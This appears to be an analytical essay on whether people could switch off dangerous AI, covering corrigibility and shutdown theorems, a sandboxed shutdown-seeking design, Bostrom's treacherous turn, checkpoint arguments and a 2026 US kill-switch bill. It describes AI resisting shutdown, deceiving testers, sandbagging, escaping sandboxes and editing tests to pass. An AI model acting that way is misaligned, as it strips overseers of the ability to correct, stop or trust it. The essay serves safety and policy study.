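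Suppose an AI knows whether a piece of code is old or new, and the human knows only whether the computer's system is old or new. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, where it crashes the computer. If the AI always asks before running code, the human does best to say yes only on the new system, and the average value is 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because the human can infer from being asked that the code is new. So an AI that is trying to help can have a good reason not to ask every time. Here the result is that a few files stay undeleted, but an AI that controlled something dangerous might reason the same way.

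A more basic limit is that the robot in these games already aims to benefit the human. If someone reaches for the off switch of a machine that aims only to make paperclips, that is evidence that the person dislikes what the machine is doing, but not that it will make fewer paperclips by continuing. The off-switch game therefore describes a machine that engineers might like to build, but doesn't show whether they can build it.

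### Neither resisting nor seeking

Another approach is to make a machine accept shutdown whatever its other goals. Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) called a system "corrigible" if it lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair its safety measures if they break, and preserves the programmers' control as it changes. They found it hard to design even the off switch, because a system has a reason to keep people from using the switch if it values shutting down less than staying on, and a reason to press the switch itself if it values shutting down more. The best they could do was make the system value both outcomes equally.

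*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that make the difficulty more precise. The first links an agent's preferences to its actions. Suppose that staying on is worth 10 to an agent, shutting down is worth 9, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 9.5 on average. Reducing the chance of a press to 10% raises that average to 9.9, so the agent will do so if it can. If shutting down were worth 11 instead, the agent would try to get the button pressed. It has no reason to interfere only if staying on and shutting down are worth exactly the same.

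According to the second theorem, a useful agent will seldom be in that position. Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It may have a short run or a long run before it shuts down, and it can discover 0 to 5 facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3, it must prefer a long run with 4 to the short run with 3, because it prefers 4 facts to 3 in long runs. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and by this reasoning the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has some reason to interfere with the button.

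The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose an agent prefers discovering 4 facts today and 7 tomorrow to discovering 5 each day, and prefers discovering 5 each day to discovering 5 today and then shutting down. It must then prefer the first option to the last, so it will give up a fact today to be running tomorrow. People want patient agents because long projects need them, but the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control its own shutdown.

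These theorems hold only for agents that meet certain conditions, such as being able to rank any two outcomes, thinking at least one step ahead and, for the first theorem, not caring whether they have tampered with the button. Thornley doesn't claim that every AI will meet these conditions, and uses the theorems to work out which one a designer should try to break.

Thorstad argues that the condition about tampering need not hold. Thorstad's dog would rather eat whatever it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to stay on but prefer to stop once someone asks it to, either because the request is a sign that something is badly wrong or because the agent cares about what people want. Thorstad admits that the dog doesn't always obey, but adds that "he will not eat me".

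The dog is a fair example of how an animal can be safe without being perfectly obedient. However, people have bred dogs for thousands of years, and an owner could usually overpower a dog that attacked. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, doubts that engineers could reliably train a dislike of tampering, because tampering is a complicated idea. Thornley observes that an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying the user. An agent would have to learn this difference, and its trainers can't easily check that it has.

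Thornley would instead drop the condition that an agent can rank any two outcomes. Somebody may have no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and still prefer the mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley wants agents to lack a preference between runs of different lengths in the same way. Such an agent would choose the better of two runs of the same length, but pick at random between a short run and a long one, however good either was. It would behave much like a person who was certain that nothing they did could change the date of their death. Thornley argues that these preferences would keep even a paperclip maker from resisting shutdown, and that they are easier to train than good values because they are so simple.

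Thornley's agent can do worse than an ordinary one when staying on longer is useful. In a simple game Thorstad discusses, an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. If the long game offers ten coins and the short game one, an ordinary agent presses the button and gets ten, while Thornley's agent leaves the length to chance and averages 5.5. Thorstad calls this sort of loss a safety tax, and argues that we need a better idea of how likely AI is to resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept it.

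### An AI that wants to be off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving AI systems the goal of being shut down, which Soares and Thornley were trying to avoid. Such a system has no reason to take over the world if it can simply stop. Soares and colleagues had objected that it would manipulate people into stopping it, perhaps by frightening them. Goldstein thinks this problem is not so serious. The manipulation would at least end with the AI off, although the system could do real harm in order to frighten people enough.

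Conitzer, who presented a version of the proposal at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, compares it to a safety valve. The AI's main goal is to shut itself down, and its second goal, while it can't, is to do useful work. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers that limit what software can reach. The inner barrier is deliberately weak and the outer one is as strong as possible, with an off button between them. If the AI becomes capable enough to break through the inner barrier, it reaches the button and presses it. For example, engineers could set up a web page that shuts the AI down when anyone visits it. An AI that gained free access to the internet would then visit that page.

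Conitzer acknowledges several problems. The AI might blow up the world to shut itself down, or first create other AIs to make sure it stayed off. It might learn to manipulate people before it could get past the inner barrier. It might waste time looking for a way to shut itself down. People might also come to depend on an AI that worked well for years, then lose it when it found a way to do so.

Conitzer also lists the assumptions needed to prove that the design prevents dangerous AI. Every dangerous ability would need a weaker form that is enough to reach the button. Developers would have to try a system at that weaker level before building a stronger one, the system would have to press the button at once, and the developers would then have to stop. A sudden jump in capability would break the second assumption, because the first system able to reach the button might also be able to get past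 the outer barrier. Conitzer presents the design as one safeguard among several, which seems about right, since it would help even if only some dangerous abilities let a system reach the button.

### The treacherous turn

An off switch is useful only if somebody sees a reason to press it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how a system might avoid giving people a reason. If it has goals that they would object to, and knows that they are testing it, its best plan may be to behave well until they can no longer stop it. The switch may work during that time, but nobody presses it. Bostrom called the moment when the system stops behaving well the "treacherous turn".

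Suppose an attempt to escape human control has a 5% chance of succeeding today and a 90% chance in five years, and that a failed attempt leads to permanent shutdown. Waiting is the better plan if the system has more than a 1 in 18 chance of still being in use in five years. Companies replace their models much sooner than that, so a present-day model might have little to gain from waiting. But Bostrom thought a system might welcome its shutdown if it expected the programmers to build a successor with similar goals.

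The obvious way to find out whether an AI is safe is to test it repeatedly in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. Bostrom objects that a dangerous AI would behave well in the tests too. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher worries that this objection undermines the evidence from testing. He compares it with a reply to William Rowe's argument that pointless suffering is evidence against God. Believers known as sceptical theists reply that people understand too little to tell whether suffering that looks pointless really is, since God may have reasons beyond our understanding. Bostrom similarly says that a superintelligence may have plans we can't understand.

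Critics of sceptical theism, the view that humans cannot know whether suffering serves some greater good, say it would leave a believer who found a badly injured child in the woods unsure whether to help. Danaher sees a similar problem with Bostrom's argument that an AI could hide its intentions. Such an AI might also hide its abilities by failing tests on purpose, so a self-driving car, or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, might already be a superintelligence waiting for its chance.

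Danaher considers two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. Perhaps this is absurd, and we should drop or revise the idea of the treacherous turn and keep trusting careful tests. Or perhaps Bostrom is right, and we should be much more worried than he is and stop AI research altogether.

Danaher supports the first conclusion by likening Bostrom to David Hume, who argued that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. A closer comparison is a bookkeeper who plans to steal from a firm and keeps perfect accounts until nobody else checks them, because the bookkeeper, unlike the sun, is trying to win trust. Employers know that this happens, so they don't treat a year of clean accounts as proof of honesty, but they still hire bookkeepers.

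Good behaviour is stronger evidence that a system is safe when a dangerous system would be likely to give itself away. Suppose half of all systems of some kind are dangerous, and testing would expose 80% of the dangerous ones. All the safe systems pass, along with a fifth of the dangerous ones, so a system that passes has a 1 in 6 chance of being dangerous. If testing would expose none of the dangerous ones, the chance stays at 1 in 2. Danaher's first conclusion therefore fits Watson, which would have had to hide an extraordinary ability from everyone who built it. The second fits a superintelligence better, because a superintelligence would presumably be better than people at deception too.

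If good behaviour tells us little about a superintelligence, engineers need other evidence. They can look at what happens inside a system, although Bostrom thought a clever enough AI might disguise its thinking if it suspected that people were watching. They can study less capable versions, which may try to deceive people before they are good at it. They can also give a system less reason to hide, as with Conitzer's AI, which would reveal a new ability by using it to reach the off button. Some protections, such as the 15-minute limit on the garden valve, don't depend on knowing the system's goals.

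## Would people switch it off in time?

People can avoid having to outwit a superintelligence by stopping the project before one exists, or before it controls anything that could kill them. This is probably the best version of the switch-off claim, because it does not depend on a last-minute contest with a machine that may be hiding its aims. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call it the checkpoints argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The shortest version they found is Steven Pinker's "don't build one", his remedy for an imagined "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful and impossible to tamper with.

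### Decisions along the way

The AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the argument in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*. They assume that people could build a superintelligence, and ask how it could drive humanity extinct. One species wipes out another, they write, by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. They conclude that none of these fits AI today, and that people would have to make many decisions before any of them did.

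AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply everything it runs on, including electricity, chips and cables. It could do without people only if machines had taken over mining, shipping, chip-making and the building of power stations and data centres. Each major step towards such an economy would give people a chance to reconsider. AI cannot hunt people unless somebody gives it control of weapons of mass destruction. The essay urges everyone to stop governments from building autonomous versions of these weapons. AI affects the climate through the energy used by its data centres, which people build.

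Richards and colleagues think that flawed AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for example if armed forces let it launch nuclear weapons. They consider extinction very unlikely but not impossible. Their main point is that people would get plenty of warning.

They also expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity because it would need us, much as people need the plants that produce oxygen. This is not very comforting, because people have cut down many forests, and a system would lose this reason to protect us once machines could do our work. The essay's answer to manipulation is weaker still. To stop an AI from talking people into building power stations for it, they propose training and software like those that companies use against phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords. Phishing still works even though companies have used both for many years.

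Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in steps. In slightly simpler words:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, creating a fully automated economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and leaving it on once it poses a threat.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to step in.
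4. Therefore people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

A strength of the argument is that people need to stop at only one of the five checkpoints, whereas a kill switch works only if several conditions all hold. If people had an even chance of stopping at each checkpoint, and the chances were independent, they would miss all five only 1 time in 32.

But the chances are probably not independent, because whatever makes people continue past one checkpoint, such as the hope of profit, may make them continue past the next. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance of pressure so strong that people continue past every checkpoint. The chance that they continue past all five is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/32, or 22.5%, and adding more checkpoints could not bring it below 20%.

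The conclusion also says only that people *can* prevent the threat. A smoker has a checkpoint before every cigarette.

### Before and after superintelligence

Swoboda and colleagues agree that human decisions will shape AI, and point out that people who fear extinction think so too. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation where Uuk works, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Swoboda and colleagues see the letter as an attempt to put the checkpoints argument into practice. They dispute which checkpoints would work.

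They have little faith in any attempt to switch off a superintelligence once it exists. It could make money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and break into computers. By the time people tried to switch it off, it might have copies in many places, and power grids and banks might depend on it so heavily that stopping it would do great damage.

Swoboda and colleagues seem right about the off switch, but too quick about resources. They rely mostly on the definition of a superintelligence, which doesn't establish how much thinking alone can achieve. A brilliant trader with billions of dollars still has to buy power stations from the people who build them, and a skilled hacker can't use hacking to open a valve that only turns by hand. So the point in *Noema* about mines, chips and electricity withstands their argument better than Schmidt's suggestion that people would notice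 and turn the computers off. However, an AI's need for human suppliers protects people only if the suppliers realise what they are supplying.

Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in Pinker's checkpoint of not building a dangerous system at all. But they doubt that people would recognise the danger before building it, or that everyone would then agree not to build it. Models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, methods for looking inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations, and progress sometimes comes in jumps. No leading AI company joined the 2023 pause. Swoboda and colleagues argue that if companies would not stop when AI earned them fairly little, there is no good reason to expect them to stop when the stakes are highest.

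The failed pause is weaker evidence than it looks. The companies may have refused because they didn't think their next models were dangerous, and if so, they were right about those models. Still, their refusal suggests that a warning about future danger is not enough to make companies stop when no damage has happened yet.

### Keeping watch for a thousand years

People might build extremely powerful AI and rely on catching and disabling any system that turns against them. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, calls this "oversight" and presents it as one of four main ways humanity could survive AI. The others are that scientists never manage to build such systems, that people ban them, and that the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity.

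The paper's main objection to oversight is that it would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a person who has to approve an action or a switch that has to work. The philosophers consider a period of a few thousand years, over which even small risks add up. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance that it lasts 1,000 years is 0.999 to the thousandth power, or about 37%. For a 95% chance, the yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 19,000.

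Over 20 years, however, a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to only about 2%. Almost any safeguard, including those against nuclear war, looks hopeless over thousands of years, so the objection is much less alarming to someone who mainly wants to know whether their children will be safe. But the yearly risk may not stay the same. The philosophers expect that whenever people find they can control a system, they will build a more powerful one. AI may also help improve the safeguards, but the philosophers expect progress in safety and progress in power to alternate, leaving periods when the safeguards are behind.

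Oversight would not have to be the only safeguard. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that extremely powerful AI never arrives would put the total risk at 5% if they expected oversight and well-chosen goals together to succeed in three out of four cases where it does arrive.

*Defending Alignment*, Svarc's reply to the paper and one of several, questions whether powerful AI would try to destroy humanity, since countries have conflicting goals and seek power but do not usually try to wipe each other out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that countries hold back partly because they can hurt each other, and that people may be unable to hurt a vastly more powerful AI.

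Leonard Dung suggested that well-behaved AI systems could restrain dangerous ones, and the three philosophers accept this as a fifth way humanity might survive. Suppose half of all superintelligent systems are on humanity's side. If only one such system exists, humanity has an even chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain, humanity's side might end up with half of the world's resources. The philosophers add that the systems might fight instead, that destroying humanity might be easier than protecting it, and that safe systems might be less capable than unsafe ones. Dung's proposal also differs substantially from the claim that people would switch AI off, because other AI systems would do it.

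Kate Vredenburgh raised a difficulty that also affects the checkpoints argument. If the danger builds up slowly, no single year of AI development will look alarming enough to justify a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that people should take into account how each year makes later development more likely, and that the total risk must at some point exceed what is acceptable. They admit that it may be hard to tell when, and if people can't tell, they won't know at which checkpoint to stop.

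### What else would stop

Dependence is one reason people might leave a system on even after noticing that it is dangerous. A hospital that needs to read 1,000 scans a day might have 20 radiologists who can each read 50. In the first year after buying an AI system that also reads scans, the hospital could switch it off and its staff could still read them all. But if half of the radiologists retire over the next ten years and the hospital doesn't replace them, switching the system off would leave 500 scans unread every day, including some that show cancer.

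The same could happen in a firm that uses AI to pay wages or a public office that uses it to handle benefit claims. If they all rent the same model from one company, a single order would stop them at once. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern about businesses that rely on a model the government might shut down. The attack on Synnovis showed that losing a laboratory's computers can contribute to a death. An official who orders a shutdown may therefore have to accept definite harm to patients in order to prevent something that may never happen.

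Cappelen and colleagues think widespread use can create a "point of no return", after which people find it very hard to give up AI. Hospitals can at least delay that point. If this one kept 15 radiologists and practised a day without AI every month, it would have a backlog of 250 scans instead of 500, and its staff would know what to do. But the five extra salaries would look like waste in every year when nothing went wrong.

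### Stopping alone

Michael Vermeer, who thought a local switch was probably trivial to make, also told Hall that the incentives were "not aligned" to use even an easy one. A company that stops a profitable system loses money immediately, while the benefit goes to everyone, including rivals that keep theirs running. If customers can move to another company's model within an hour, the company may lose them without making anybody safer, because the other model may be just as dangerous.

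A rule that applied to every company would remove much of this problem. This may be partly why Amodei and Altman, who compete with each other, both called for slower development and more government oversight.

Countries face a similar difficulty, and no government can impose a rule on all of them. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that anger over jobs lost to automation might lead people to ban further AI development. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it. If Europe banned AI development, they say, the United States and China might carry on, and their faster economic growth would tempt others to join them. They also know of no good example of worker unrest permanently stopping automation in an industry. The nearest they can find is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol.

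### When to believe an alarm

Suppose a system might cause a $10 billion disaster, and shutting it down for a day costs $100 million. On average, shutting it down is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. But someone who shuts it down at just above 1% will do so unnecessarily about 99 times in 100, and will have to explain a $100 million loss each time. Even the one shutdown that prevents a disaster may look like a mistake, because the disaster won't have happened. Someone who leaves the system running at the same risk will usually have no loss to explain.

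People also find it hard to tell what caused an alarm. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the broadcaster CNN. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the government investigated and found neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated operation by another country. Anyone who had blamed a rogue AI and ordered a shutdown on the first day would apparently have caused a second disruption.

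An investigation that finds nothing can be misleading too. The cancer centre in Tyler switched off its Therac-25 after the first accident, found no fault and switched it on again. The machine then gave another patient a fatal overdose of radiation.

Experts disagree about whether there is much cause for alarm. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and warned that AI developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in an interview that AI systems do not yet take over computers on their own and resist shutdown, and that the debate over kill switches shows how "nontechnical" some people are. Giella adds that Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring.

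The attack on Hugging Face partly supports Gates. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers by themselves, but OpenAI could stop them once it knew they were its own. Better monitoring would therefore have helped more than a better off switch. But Gates's "not yet" leaves open what people should prepare for.

Swoboda and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risk from AI that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. An official with an hour to decide whether to shut a system down could find a distinguished expert to support either choice. In the United States, that official would also work for a president who has called the danger a hoax.

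### When people have acted

Even so, people do stop valuable machines. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, though only after its second crash. US regulators kept it grounded for 20 months, at enormous cost to Boeing.

OpenAI paused training in August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. This is good evidence that competition doesn't always stop a company from pausing, because a pause gives rivals time to catch up. It is weaker evidence that people would switch off a system they depend on, since no hospital or bank relies on a model that is still in training.

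OpenAI's new rule is also encouraging. Responders must halt flagged activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, so they need a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop. Under this rule, the staff who let the test continue in June 2026 would have had to justify doing so. The rule also gives some protection to an employee who stops something expensive and turns out to be wrong. But OpenAI can change the rule, and will probably be tempted to if most alarms turn out to be false.

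*AI Survival Stories* considers an accident one of the likelier routes to a ban on more powerful AI. It gives the example of the *Hindenburg*, the airship whose destruction by fire in 1937 helped end passenger airship travel. A very large accident would be more persuasive than a small one, but it is less likely. People would also have to see clearly that AI had caused the accident and that a small fix would not prevent another. Many deadly technologies never meet these conditions, including cars, which are still allowed although they kill more than a million people a year.

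An off switch that works well on present systems might therefore make people less willing to use the earlier checkpoints. In the paper's hypothetical example, a safety device stops an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, so nobody feels any need to stop AI development. Ten years later, a more powerful system gets past the same device and destroys humanity. The authors say they do not support causing accidents, but the example is a reason to take near misses seriously.

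### The AI Kill Switch Act

The attack on Hugging Face was a near miss of this kind. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in the US Congress to require off switches. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at US cloud prices. It would cover a company only if the company offered such a system to others and had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

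The company would have to keep the ability to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. It would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order the company to slow the system down or shut it down. The bill counts each of these as an incident, unless it happens during structured testing:

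- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

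Only one of the four requires any deaths or damage, so the government could act on a warning sign. But agents can take thousands of actions in half an hour, so a company could meet the 15-day reporting deadline and still tell the government long after the harm was done.

A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger maximum comes to $7.3 billion a year. If a system brought in more than that, obeying the order would cost its owner more in lost revenue than the fine would. The government could also take the company to court, which would probably matter more than the fine.

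The bill deals with dependence better than with speed. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether users could move to a backup or an earlier version of the system. Falling back on an earlier version is a good idea because the hospital with too few radiologists could keep reading scans, but it would not help if the earlier version had the same fault.

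The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began during an internal test and used a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill concerns systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. Lawyers could argue that it no longer counted as a test once the agents broke into another company. Even so, the bill is weakest when a company is testing its newest and least familiar model. It also could not give a developer control over copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

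At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it in January. Its prospects may improve then, because Democrats will control both houses and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House.

Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, reported in September that Senator Rand Paul had blocked a similar bill from John Kennedy, a fellow Republican, that would have made developers install an emergency shutdown. Paul wanted Congress to understand AI better before regulating it, according to Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, a column that takes Paul's side. Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the US standards agency write guidelines for tracking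 AI agents and identifying who runs them. This could be useful, since OpenAI took days to realize that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own.

Some people in the industry, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, want the law to require kill switches, but the UK government has refused to introduce such a requirement. In both countries, each company still largely decides for itself whether to have a way to stop its most powerful system, and when to use it.

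### A switch in the wrong hands

A government that can shut down a dangerous AI system can also shut down a harmless one. It could threaten a company that had criticised it or, shortly before an election, cut off a tool that its opponents were using.

The AI Kill Switch Act leaves some room for this because it defines an incident so broadly. Claude Code sometimes edits a test to make it easier to pass, which is not what its developer or user wanted. Read literally, the bill might count that as a loss of control. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide what was proportionate, issue the order and hear the company's first appeal. The system could stay off during the appeal, which would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days.

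Some protections would apply after a shutdown. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, and the company could ask a federal court to review it. Waiting until then makes sense because a judge who had to approve every order in advance might not act in time to prevent the disaster. One possible compromise would be to let an order take effect immediately but expire after three days unless a judge renewed it. A government could still do a lot of damage in three days, but it could not quietly keep a company closed for months.

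Outsiders might also misuse the power to switch off AI. A hostile country that wanted to disrupt American hospitals could fake an incident that convinces the US government to switch off the AI the hospitals use, without having to break into the hospitals' own systems.
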